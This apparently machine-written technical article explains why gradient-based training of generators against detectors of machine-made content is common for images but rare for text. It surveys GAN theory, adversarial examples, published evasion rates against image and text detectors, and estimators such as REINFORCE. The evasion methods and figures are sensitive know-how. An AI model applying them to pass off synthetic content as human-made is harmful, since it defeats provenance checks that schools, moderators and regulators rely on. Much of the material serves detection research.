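# Training generators to pass a detector: why gradient methods that work for images have been slow to reach text

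## Generators, detectors and the loss that connects them

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that produces new images or text after training on large amounts of existing material. A detector is a second network that estimates whether a machine made a given image or text. Engineers can use the detector's output as part of the generator's training signal, so that the generator changes until the detector labels its output as real. This technique has been standard for images since 2014 but is rare for text.

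*GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a model that rewrites machine text to evade detectors, says that training on a detector's penalty is widespread in computer vision but "not commonly used in the NLP domain" (natural language processing). It attributes the difference to the fact that a language model picks each word from a list of probabilities, and no gradient passes back through that choice. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) and *RADAR* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news, give the same explanation.

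Both parts of this claim need testing. The contrast between images and text may be less sharp than it sounds, and the picking of words may not be its main cause. There are at least three other possible explanations. One is that any change to a text is visible, unlike some changes to an image. Another is that ordinary training made language models so good that few people needed a detector's help. The third is that reinforcement learning, which needs only the detector's score, may now do the same job.

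### Pixels, tokens and gradients

A classifier maps an input to a label, usually by computing a probability for each label. A detector is a classifier with two labels, real (or human) and machine-made. For example, an image might have four grey pixels, with brightnesses 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A toy detector multiplies these by 1, 3, −2 and 0, adds the products, and subtracts 0.5 to get 1.4. It then uses the logistic function to convert 1.4 into a probability of 0.80 that the image is machine-made.

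A loss is a single number that training is meant to reduce. For a generator whose images should pass as real, a natural choice is −log(1 − p), where p is the detector's probability that the image is machine-made. This loss is close to zero when p is close to zero, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) train an image generator on this loss in *Where Detectors Fail*. For the four pixels, the loss is 1.62.

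The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Here it is (0.80, 2.41, −1.60, 0), so brightening the second pixel raises the loss fastest, brightening the third lowers it, and changing the fourth has no effect. Darkening the first two pixels by 0.05 each and brightening the third by 0.05 lowers the detector's probability from 0.80 to 0.75. The chain rule gives all four numbers at once, so there is no need to test changes one at a time. The same calculation continues backwards into whatever network produced the pixels.

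Text, unlike an image, enters a network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each replaced by a number. Meng and colleagues use the sentence "Different LMs possess different tokenizers" as an example. The language model BART splits it, with its full stop, into eight tokens, numbered 44863, 226, 13123, 15256, 430, 19233, 11574 and 4. GPT-2 splits it the same way but uses different numbers, and BERT splits it into nine tokens. The numbers are only labels. Token 430 is "different", but there is no token 430.5, and token 431 need not have a similar meaning. The network uses each label to look up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector of numbers, and all later calculation uses it. A text detector therefore does have a gradient with respect to embeddings, but the difficulty arises one step earlier, where the generator chooses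 the token.

To write the next token, a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sampling then draws one token with those probabilities. If the second score rises by 0.01, the probabilities shift smoothly, but the same random draw almost always gives the same token, and otherwise gives a different one. The detector's loss, as a function of the scores, is therefore flat with occasional jumps, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. This is why sampling is called non-differentiable. Several estimators work around this problem, with different drawbacks.

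### Three things people call adversarial

"Adversarial" describes three set-ups that differ in what the optimisation changes. In the table below, "weights" means the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Set-up | What changes | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The pixels or words of one item | The classifier | One altered item |
| Generator against a fixed detector | The generator's weights | The detector | A generator that can process any number of items |
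| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | The weights of generator and discriminator, in alternation | Only the real data | A generator whose output resembles the data |

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. A classifier h labels an input x correctly as y. An adversarial example is another input x′ that h labels as something else, although a person could hardly tell x′ from x. Finding one is a constrained minimisation:

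min ℓ(x′, y; h) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε

The loss ℓ is low when the classifier errs, ρ measures how noticeable the change is, and ε is the most change the attacker will accept. For images, ρ can be the largest change to any pixel, but text has no equally obvious measure. The attacker runs a new search for each item. The target does not have to be a trained classifier; *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports successful attacks on image detectors that contain none.

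Training a generator against a fixed detector moves most of the computation into training, so that altering each new image is fast. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network of about 8 million weights to take in a synthetic image and return a nearly identical one that a frozen detector would label as real. The training loss had one term for the detector's output and another for the distance from the original image. Across 20 pairings of detector and image generator, the detectors caught an average of only 0.71% of the altered fakes. They caught 1.56% and 0.35% with two methods that optimise each image separately, so training one network for all images was about as effective. On one detector, the trained network was also 28 times as fast per image as the first of those methods.

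In a GAN, the detector also learns and is usually called a discriminator. It trains to separate real samples from generated ones while the generator trains to defeat it, as *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) explains. The aim is realistic output, which other detectors may still catch. In *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) collected images from several GANs, each trained against its own discriminator, and built eight separate detectors. These averaged 96% accuracy on faces and 99% on other objects, so training against a discriminator had not enabled the GANs to evade other detectors reliably. Zhao and Stamm then trained a GAN-style generator to alter images, using a frozen detector in place of the discriminator. When they had access to the detector's internals, the altered images got past the detectors about 94% of the time for faces and 92% for objects.

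This bears on the claim by Meng and colleagues, because their example of common practice in vision is the GAN, while their own method uses a fixed detector. Discriminator losses are routine for images. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) calls them "widely used" for compressing diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, into models that need only a few. *ROAD* (2026) trains large text-to-image generators this way using only an adversarial loss, and *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds such a loss to diffusion models that are already trained. There is much less work on training against a frozen detector, which Awad and colleagues describe as "less explored" even for images.

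For text, both practices are uncommon. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning* notes that early text GANs were unstable and generally did worse than models trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which trains a model to give high probability to real text. Meng and colleagues present their rewriting model as the first gradient-based one aimed at text detectors. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an overview of related attacks, in which the rewriting systems that use detector feedback do so to filter training examples, rank candidates or reward the model. Images and text therefore do differ, but more for GANs than for fixed detectors.

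### Access to the detector

An attacker with white-box access has the detector's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the detector's outputs, and studies differ in how much those outputs reveal. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) let their text rewriter query only a probability for each text, although the detectors were open source and their gradients were available. In *PolyJuice Makes It Real* (2025), a study of image detectors, the attacker gets only a label, real or fake. Zhao and Stamm also consider a "zero-knowledge" attacker who cannot query the target.

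None of these conditions rules out gradient methods. An attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate, a similar detector that they control, and the result may carry over to the target. Awad and colleagues test this for images, and Meng and colleagues test it for text, using a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. Limited access makes attacks harder for both images and text, so it is unlikely to explain why text lags behind.

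### Measuring who wins

Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector labels correctly, and it depends heavily on the mix of human and machine text. If one essay in ten is machine-written, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, therefore distinguish the false negative rate (the share of machine text that passes as human) from the false positive rate (the share of human text that the detector flags). Most detectors output a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

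The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is stricter. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, only 1% of human texts, then measures the share of machine texts it catches. Ranganath and Ramesh prefer this measure because a false positive can implicate an innocent writer, and even a flag that a person later overrules wastes time and damages reputations.

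AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran machine text through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and scored it with nine detectors. For one of them, Binoculars, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. All nine detectors caught less machine text at that false-positive rate, while five of them showed a higher AUC. Paraphrasing had made the machine scores more uniform, which improves the average ranking but leaves fewer texts with scores above a strict threshold. The AUC gains also depended on altering only the machine text. When Shill and Nandi altered the human texts in the same way, no significant gain remained for any attack in the study.

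Papers on attacks mostly report an evasion rate, the share of machine-made items that the detector labels as human or real. This rate depends on the detector's threshold. One of the detectors in *GradEscape* wrongly flags 14.8% of human-written news articles but only 0.6% of human answers in a question-answering collection. If that detector were held to 1% false positives on the news articles, the evasion rate there would be the same or higher. Ranganath and Ramesh fix the threshold at that level, so their success rate is one minus the detection rate. Evasion rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. They also mean little without a check on quality, since a rewriter that replaced every input with the same human-written paragraph could score close to 100%.

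### What depends on the outcome

Shill and Nandi note that schools, content moderators and employers already use text detectors. Image detectors are used against fake identities, fraud and invented news. The law has added to the demand for provenance, the record of where an item came from. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies in the European Union have had to label AI content that looks authentic since 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the duty also covers text, and that the developer Anthropic has set out how it will mark the output of its Claude models. A mark helps only if the producer adds it and nobody removes it, so unmarked items still require detectors.

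Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors of machine-generated text in 2025. The best commercial one had false positive and false negative rates near zero, and it remained largely accurate when the text had been run through a tool sold for disguising it. But that tool had not been trained against the detector, which would have been a much harder test.

Attacks can also be used to improve detectors. Cao and colleagues trained an image generator until a detector mislabeled its output, then retrained the detector on those images. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and on fake images, rose by 14.6% for one type of detector and 6.5% for another across seven benchmarks, which included images from generators not used in training. Two more rounds with the first detector added 1.3% and 0.7%. With enough rounds the procedure would come close to a GAN, though its aim is to produce a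 better detector rather than a better generator. Meng and colleagues similarly retrained a text detector on the output of their rewriting model. The retrained detector worked well against that model but much less well against a second one trained in the same way.

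## How a detector's gradient trains an image generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). Its discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. In the earlier four-pixel example, p was the probability that an image was machine-made, so D = 1 − p.

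Training adjusts both networks according to one quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first E is an average over real images, and the second is an average over random inputs z. V is high when D is close to 1 on real images and close to 0 on generated ones. Updates to the discriminator raise V, while updates to the generator lower it by making D(G(z)) larger.

For any given generator there is a best possible discriminator. Suppose an image x has density p_data(x) among real images and p_g(x) among generated ones. Its contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is largest when

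D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

An image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones should therefore get 0.75. Substituting this discriminator into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. So a generator that minimises V against the best discriminator reproduces the real distribution, and D is then 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this point, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can adjust the distribution p_g directly. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and they acknowledged that the proof does not cover that case.

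The generator's part of V also gives a weak gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects an image. The discriminator computes a score s and converts it to a probability D with the logistic function. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so at D = 0.01 the gradient has a size of only 0.01. This is the usual situation early in training, when generated images are poor. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D(G(z)) instead. Its derivative is −(1 − D), which has a size of 0.99 at the same point. This is called the non-saturating loss, and it is the same as the −log(1 − p) used in the four-pixel example.

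### From the discriminator's output to the generator's weights

Let L be the non-saturating loss and θ one of the generator's weights. The chain rule splits the effect of θ on L into three factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂D · ∂D/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The first factor is −1/D. The second has one entry per pixel, which gives that pixel's effect on the discriminator's output. The third gives the weight's effect on each pixel. The product sums the contributions of all the pixels.

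In the four-pixel example, the product of the first two factors was (0.80, 2.41, −1.60, 0). Suppose raising θ by a small amount brightens the first two pixels by the same amount, darkens the third by half as much, and darkens the fourth by the full amount. The derivative is then 0.80 × 1 + 2.41 × 1 + (−1.60) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−1) = 4.01. Lowering θ by 0.01 cuts the loss from 1.62 to 1.58. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes this derivative for every weight in a single backward pass.

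Every link in this chain has a derivative. The logarithm is smooth for any D between 0 and 1. The layers of both networks multiply and add numbers, then apply simple functions that have a slope everywhere except perhaps at isolated points. The generator's last layer outputs each brightness as a real number, which the discriminator takes as input, so a tiny change in a weight produces a tiny change in D. A language model has no usable derivative at this step because it outputs a choice of token.

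Randomness does not in itself block the gradient. A GAN draws its random numbers before applying any of the generator's weights, and everything after that is a fixed calculation. Image files store brightness in whole steps, usually 256, but the rounding happens when someone saves the file, so the gradient does not have to pass through it during training.

Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares GAN training to an unusual kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives the gradient of its reward as well as the reward itself. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the reward is one number, while the gradient has 196,608 entries, each with a direction and a size.

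### Instability and mode collapse

Ordinary training reduces one loss, and most steps make progress. In a GAN, a step that helps one network can undo the progress of the other. In a toy game with the same problem, one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle the equilibrium, moving about 0.5% further away with each step. The tutorial reports that GANs often seem to oscillate in a similar way, moving from one kind of image to another without settling.

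The most common harmful result is mode collapse, in which many different inputs z lead to nearly the same image. Complete collapse is rare, according to the tutorial, but partial collapse is common, and a generator may produce many images with the same colours or several views of the same dog. The tutorial explains collapse by the order in which the two networks are optimised. The best generator reproduces the whole range of real images if the discriminator adapts fully to each version of the generator, but if the generator instead adapts fully to each version of the discriminator, it does best by turning every z into the one image that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Training that alternates small steps between the two networks can behave like either case.

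A generator that trains against a fixed detector is always in the second case, because the detector never adapts. The image it rates highest may also look like nothing recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier can confidently recognise a class in images that have none of the class's visible features. Methods that use a fixed detector therefore need a second term in the loss to keep the images sensible.

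### Training against a fixed detector

Zhao and Stamm built their second term from pixel differences. Their generator takes an existing GAN image I and returns an altered image G(I), and its loss is

L = −log C(G(I)) + α · mean |I − G(I)|

where C is the frozen detector's probability that the image is real and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the non-saturating GAN loss with a fixed detector in place of the discriminator, and the chain rule applies to it unchanged. The network adds its output to the original image, so it only has to learn the correction. As reported above, it got past detectors more than 90% of the time on average when it had trained on their gradients. Zhao and Stamm compared this with attacks that optimise each image separately, at similar image quality. The best of these was about as successful on faces, at 93%, but reached only 74% on other objects.

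This generator edits finished images, but Cao and colleagues used a detector to train a model that creates images from text prompts, in a method they call PROBE. They started from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion and used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. A full backward pass would have to store and differentiate each of the diffusion model's many steps, so they used an existing technique that carries the gradient from the finished image back into the model without going through all of them.

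The second term compares two images made from the same prompt and the same starting noise, one by the adapted model and one by the original. A separate image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and the penalty is the squared distance between the lists. The adapted model can therefore move objects or change textures in ways for which a pixel-by-pixel penalty would be large. Without the penalty, the images lost quality and matched their prompts less well.

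Cao and colleagues retrained the detectors on a mix of the new, harder images, real images and ordinary generated ones. The gains in balanced accuracy reported above were from 63.5% to 78.1% for a detector built on the network ResNet-50, and from 87.4% to 93.9% for one built on the stronger DINOv2. Further rounds added little, which they attribute to mostly finding similar images again.

Extra training data could account for some of the improvement, so they also tried other ways of adding images. These are the results for ResNet-50 on five of the benchmarks:

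| Images added to the detector's training | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| More ordinary images from the same generator | 67.5% |
| Generated images with adversarial changes to the pixels | 70.6% |
| Images with adversarial changes made during generation | 70.2% |
| Images from the generator trained against the detector | 76.0% |

More data alone helped, but training the generator helped almost three times as much. Training the generator also helped more than changing pixels, which suggests that it exposed weaknesses in the detector that also affect ordinary images from other models. But the benefit was uneven. On images from BigGAN, an older GAN, the ResNet-50 detector stayed at chance, with 50.0% before and 49.4% after.

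### Altering one image at a time

The same gradient can alter a single image while both networks stay fixed. The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from the image x and repeats two operations:

1. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the detector's error.
2. Push any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit (the projection).

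Each step updates the change δ as δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε), where ℓ is the detector's loss on the true label. This version uses only the sign of the gradient, so even pixels with little influence move by the full step. In the four-pixel example, small steps lowered the detector's probability only slightly, but a real image has far more pixels. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of the 196,608 values in a 256-by-256 colour image by a weight whose average size is only 0.001. Moving each value by 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, can shift the score by 6.2, which is enough to take the detector's probability from 0.95 to 0.04.

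In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked an existing detector that recognised images from many GANs after training on only one. Changing each pixel by at most one of its 256 brightness levels reduced the detector's AUC almost to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every fake as more real than the real images. Changing 1% of the pixels by one level made it mislabel half of the fakes. An ordinary object classifier with the same architecture needed a distortion more than 16 times as large before its accuracy fell to chance. This is probably because detectors depend on faint, easily disturbed traces in the pixels, while object classifiers can use shapes and parts.

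More recent detectors are not much safer. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 216,000 adversarial images. The team made them from 4,800 real images and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, altering each one with three attacks at three limits on the size of the change. The attacks raised the average loss of seven detectors at once. The table gives AUC scores before and after both teams' attacks, with a limit of 16/255 for *RAID*.

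| Attack | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Farid, with full access | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Carlini and Farid, without access | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, with full access to each of seven detectors | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, each detector attacked through the other six | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, five detectors from other teams | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.67 |

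These drops are probably larger than an attacker would achieve in practice, for two reasons. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images in *RAID* as well as the fakes, so both groups moved towards the wrong side. The changes can also be visible, and *RAID* does not describe them as imperceptible. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the altered images averaged 0.85 at the smallest limit, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at the largest. But random noise within the same limits lowered AUC by only 10% to 16% of its original value, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so most of the effect comes from following the gradient.

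An attacker can also get a gradient from the detectors mentioned above that have no trained classifier. Many diffusion models use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images and restores them, so that they can work on the compressed version. These detectors run an image through such an autoencoder and measure how much the output differs from the input. A small difference suggests that the image came from a model with that autoencoder. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* describes two attacks that use the autoencoder's gradient to increase this difference. In a test on 300 synthetic and 100 real images, with only the synthetic ones changed, the AUC of three such detectors fell to 0.5 or below when the changes were limited to 3/255 or 4/255. One detector has an optional second score, based on the diffusion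 model itself, which became more reliable as the changes grew. Using this score weakened one of the two attacks considerably and the other only slightly.

### Transfer to other detectors, and compression

Zhao and Stamm tested their "zero-knowledge" attacker by training their generator against several detectors and then trying it on one they had left out. Average success fell to 75% on faces and 70% on other objects. Success against individual detectors ranged from 8% to 99%. The images also differed more from the originals.

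The best single-image attack in their comparison transferred only 10% of the time on faces and 60% on objects. The number of detectors may explain much of the gap between these attacks and the trained generator, rather than the generator having learned something more general than an attack on one image does. The single-image attacks appear to have targeted one detector at a time, while the generator trained against several. *RAID* supports this explanation. When Eddoubi and colleagues altered images against a single detector, the effect carried over mainly to detectors of similar design. Attacks on detectors built on the image-and-text model CLIP barely affected two built on older convolutional networks, whose AUC stayed at 0.93 or higher. Attacks on six detectors together reduced the AUC of those two to 0.13 and 0.26.

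Transfer was even weaker to five detectors that other teams had trained independently. Three still had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.67, having started at only 0.70 to 0.89. The other two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34.

In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019) did not need a target detector. They trained a generator to add the faint traces that a particular camera model leaves in its photographs. The discriminator learned to distinguish real photographs taken with that camera model from synthetic images, both before and after the generator altered them, so the generator had to remove signs of synthesis as well as add camera traces. Cozzolino and colleagues report that the altered images deceived GAN detectors that were not used in training. This method is closer to the original purpose of a GAN, since the generator learns to match real photographs instead of exploiting the errors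 of one classifier.

Saving or sharing an image can also undo an attack if the changes are very faint, but compression is a much less dependable defence against larger changes. When Carlini and Farid saved their images as PNG files, rounding to 256 levels erased the smallest changes they had found. They then required each change to be a whole level, and the altered images survived both PNG and JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. Cozzolino and colleagues cite earlier attacks on camera identification that worked only on uncompressed images, and they compressed their own images as part of the test. For the reconstruction-based detectors, light JPEG compression restored a little of the lost performance, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than the attack. Saving the *RAID* images as PNG files changed AUC by at most 0.01. The effect of JPEG compression on them is unknown,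 because Eddoubi and colleagues wanted to measure the worst case and did not apply it.

### Adversarial losses since diffusion

Diffusion models have largely replaced pure GANs for making images, and they do not need a discriminator. They learn to remove noise added to real images, using an ordinary loss that compares the model's prediction with a known answer. They are slow because they generate each image in many steps, so developers train a faster "student" model to reproduce the "teacher" model's results in one or a few steps. This is called distillation, and it is now a major use of adversarial losses in image generation.

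*NitroFusion2* (2026) describes a typical design. Its loss is the 2014 objective V, with the student as the generator. The discriminator is a frozen, pretrained diffusion model with small trainable layers attached to its intermediate outputs. Because the frozen model works on noisy images, training adds the same level of noise to both kinds of image: x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, where ε is random noise and t sets its share. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* calls this use of a frozen model with small trainable layers "a common practice". The design lies between a fixed detector and a full discriminator because most of the network stays fixed while the added layers continue to train.

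*Adversarial Concept Distillation for One-Step Diffusion Personalization* (2025) sums the −log D loss over several discriminators built on pretrained image-recognition models. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) uses a different loss formula and reports that adversarial training works better than self-consistency training, which makes the student's outputs agree across different steps, especially when the student has only one step. For video, *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) states that adversarial losses keep images sharper at low step counts than distribution matching, a leading alternative, does. A plausible reason is that discriminators easily detect blur, so the loss penalises it strongly.

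Most systems combine the adversarial loss with other losses. According to *ROAD*, the fast image model SDXL-Lightning was trained in one stage of direct imitation followed by four adversarial stages. *ROAD* uses only an adversarial loss, as did an earlier method tested only on small images without text prompts. Keeping the training stable still takes work, and *ROAD* found that a plain transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) performed markedly worse as a discriminator than a version with added stabilising measures. Developers also commonly include an adversarial loss when training diffusion models' autoencoders, so that fine detail stays sharp when the decoder turns the compressed version back into pixels.

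As in the original GANs, these losses are meant to improve image quality, not to evade detection. In *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation*, the images that the discriminator treats as "real" come from an eight-step teacher model rather than from photographs, and the two-step student learns to match them.

### Using a detector's score without its gradient

Image researchers do not always use a detector's gradient when they have it. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead used two detectors as a reward for reinforcement learning, to remove the glossy skin and excessive smoothness that make many generated images look artificial. One detector was a language model that can examine images for visible flaws, and the other looked for faint traces in the pixels. A third score measured how well the image matched its prompt, so that images would not become more realistic but less faithful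 to the prompt.

The training rule is GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The system produces a group of images and gives each one three scores. From each score it subtracts the group's mean for that score, then divides by the standard deviation and adds the three results. Training makes images with a high total more likely and those with a low total less likely, and no gradient passes through the detectors.

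*RealGen* applies this rule in two stages. The first trains a language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed one. A gradient from the image could not pass through the words this model chooses. The model learned to mention small imperfections and add phrases such as "shot on iPhone". In the second stage, GRPO trains the diffusion model. Cao and colleagues showed that a gradient could be used there, but the reward method avoids a backward pass through the detectors.

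Ye and colleagues checked the results with judges not used in the reward. Without the prompt model, the average probability of "real" from a separate detector, Effort, rose from 14.9% to 31.7%. The language model GPT-5 preferred the generated image to a real photograph 43% of the time, up from 13%. With the prompt model, that rose to 50%. Rewards based on human preferences helped much less with GPT-5 and lowered the Effort score, so the gain came from the detectors and not from reinforcement learning in general. GPT-5 is an imperfect substitute for human viewers, but the score from Effort, a different kind of judge, also rose.

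These are modest gains in evading detection. Even OmniAID, the pixel-level detector in the reward, gave the new images an average probability of only 38% of being real, up from 21%. In *RAID*, small pixel changes reduced the same detector's AUC from 0.78 to 0.15, although OmniAID was not among the detectors attacked directly. The comparison is loose because the measures differ and *RealGen* had to satisfy several goals at once. Still, it fits the fact that a gradient for every pixel carries more information than one score per image. The gradient can find faint patterns that mislead a detector, while *RealGen*'s rewards mostly led to visible changes.

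## Where the gradient stops in text, and three ways round it

Backpropagation carries a detector's gradient into the weights of an image generator, but in a language model it stops at the choice of token. The average loss over many generated texts still has a gradient, and researchers can estimate it in several ways. The three main methods date from 1992, 2013 and 2016, before current language models.

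### From logits to the detector

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. For the next position in a text, softmax turns the model's three scores, or logits, into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The computer then draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It outputs A if u is below 0.7, B if u is between 0.7 and 0.9, and C if u is higher. The detector uses the token's index to look up its embedding, and from that computes the probability that the text is machine-made, say 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

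The gradient passes back from the detector to the embedding, but the embedding depends on how u compares with the boundaries at 0.7 and 0.9. If u is 0.45, the token is A. Raising B's logit by 0.01 moves the boundaries to 0.6986 and 0.9002, and 0.45 is still below both. The token is still A and the detector's output does not change, so its derivative is zero with respect to the logit and every weight behind it.

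The token changes only if u lies in one of the two strips that the boundaries crossed, which happens in 0.16% of draws. The detector's output then jumps from 0.9 to 0.2, or from 0.4 to 0.2, so it has no derivative there. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, analysed the same problem in network units that output only 0 or 1. The derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold.

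Maximum likelihood training, the ordinary way to train a language model, avoids this problem. The next token comes from a real text, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave it, which is a smooth function of the logits. The gradient disappears only when the loss depends on tokens the model sampled itself.

Each sampled token also becomes part of the input for the next one. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, write the probability of a text of T tokens as a product:

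p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A different token at one position therefore changes the probabilities at every later position. Suppose the random numbers stay the same and a small change in the weights moves the boundaries at each position as much as in the example. A text of 100 tokens then has an 85% chance of staying the same, and a text of 500 tokens a 45% chance. Once one token differs, the rest of the text may differ too, and the detector's output can jump by a large amount. Longer texts have more of these jumps, but the slope between jumps is still zero.

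### The average score is differentiable

For the three tokens, the detector's average output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.71. This average is a smooth function of the logits, because the probabilities change smoothly and the three detector scores are constants. If π_k is the probability of token k and f_k is its detector score, the derivative of the average with respect to the token's logit is

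π_k · (f_k − average score)

The exact gradient is therefore (0.133, −0.102, −0.031). Lowering A's logit and raising those of B and C makes the text look less machine-made, and raising B's helps more than raising C's.

This gradient comes entirely from the jumps. Raising B's logit by 0.01 replaces A with B in 0.14% of draws, lowering the score by 0.7 each time, and C with B in 0.02% of draws, lowering it by 0.2. The average falls by 0.00102, which is 0.01 times the derivative of 0.102. Backpropagation computes the slope for one fixed value of u, so it misses the jumps.

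For whole texts the exact gradient is a sum over every text the model could write:

∇E[f(x)] = Σ f(x) ∇p(x)

Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that such a sum is impractical even for a single choice among n options, because it takes n runs of the network that computes f. For a whole text, n is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. *TaylorGAN* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of about 5,300 words and sentences of up to 50 words, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁶ sentences. Every practical method therefore estimates the gradient from a small number of sampled texts.

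### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of methods under the name REINFORCE. They depend on the fact that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so that ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this into the sum gives

∇E[f(x)] = Σ p(x) f(x) ∇log p(x) = E[f(x) ∇log p(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over texts from the generator. We can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling texts, multiplying each text's detector score by its ∇log p, and taking the mean. Williams proved that such estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradient on average. The method doesn't need the derivative of f, so it works with a black-box detector.

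For a single token, the gradient of log p with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus the probabilities. If the model samples A, this is (1, 0, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), and multiplying by A's score of 0.9 gives (0.27, −0.18, −0.09). The table shows the estimate for each possible sample. In the last two columns, a constant called a baseline is subtracted from the score before multiplying.

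| Sampled token | Probability | Score | No baseline | Baseline 0.71 | Baseline 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | (0.27, −0.18, −0.09) | (0.06, −0.04, −0.02) | (0.15, −0.10, −0.05) |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) | (0.36, −0.41, 0.05) | (0.15, −0.17, 0.02) |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | (−0.28, −0.08, 0.36) | (0.22, 0.06, −0.28) | (0.01, 0.00, −0.01) |

The probability-weighted average of each of the last three columns equals the exact gradient (apart from rounding), but individual estimates can be far off. Without a baseline, sampling B gives a positive derivative for B's logit, so a training step would make B less likely even though it has the lowest score of the three. Every score is positive, so every sampled token loses probability, and training moves in the right direction only because high-scoring tokens lose more.

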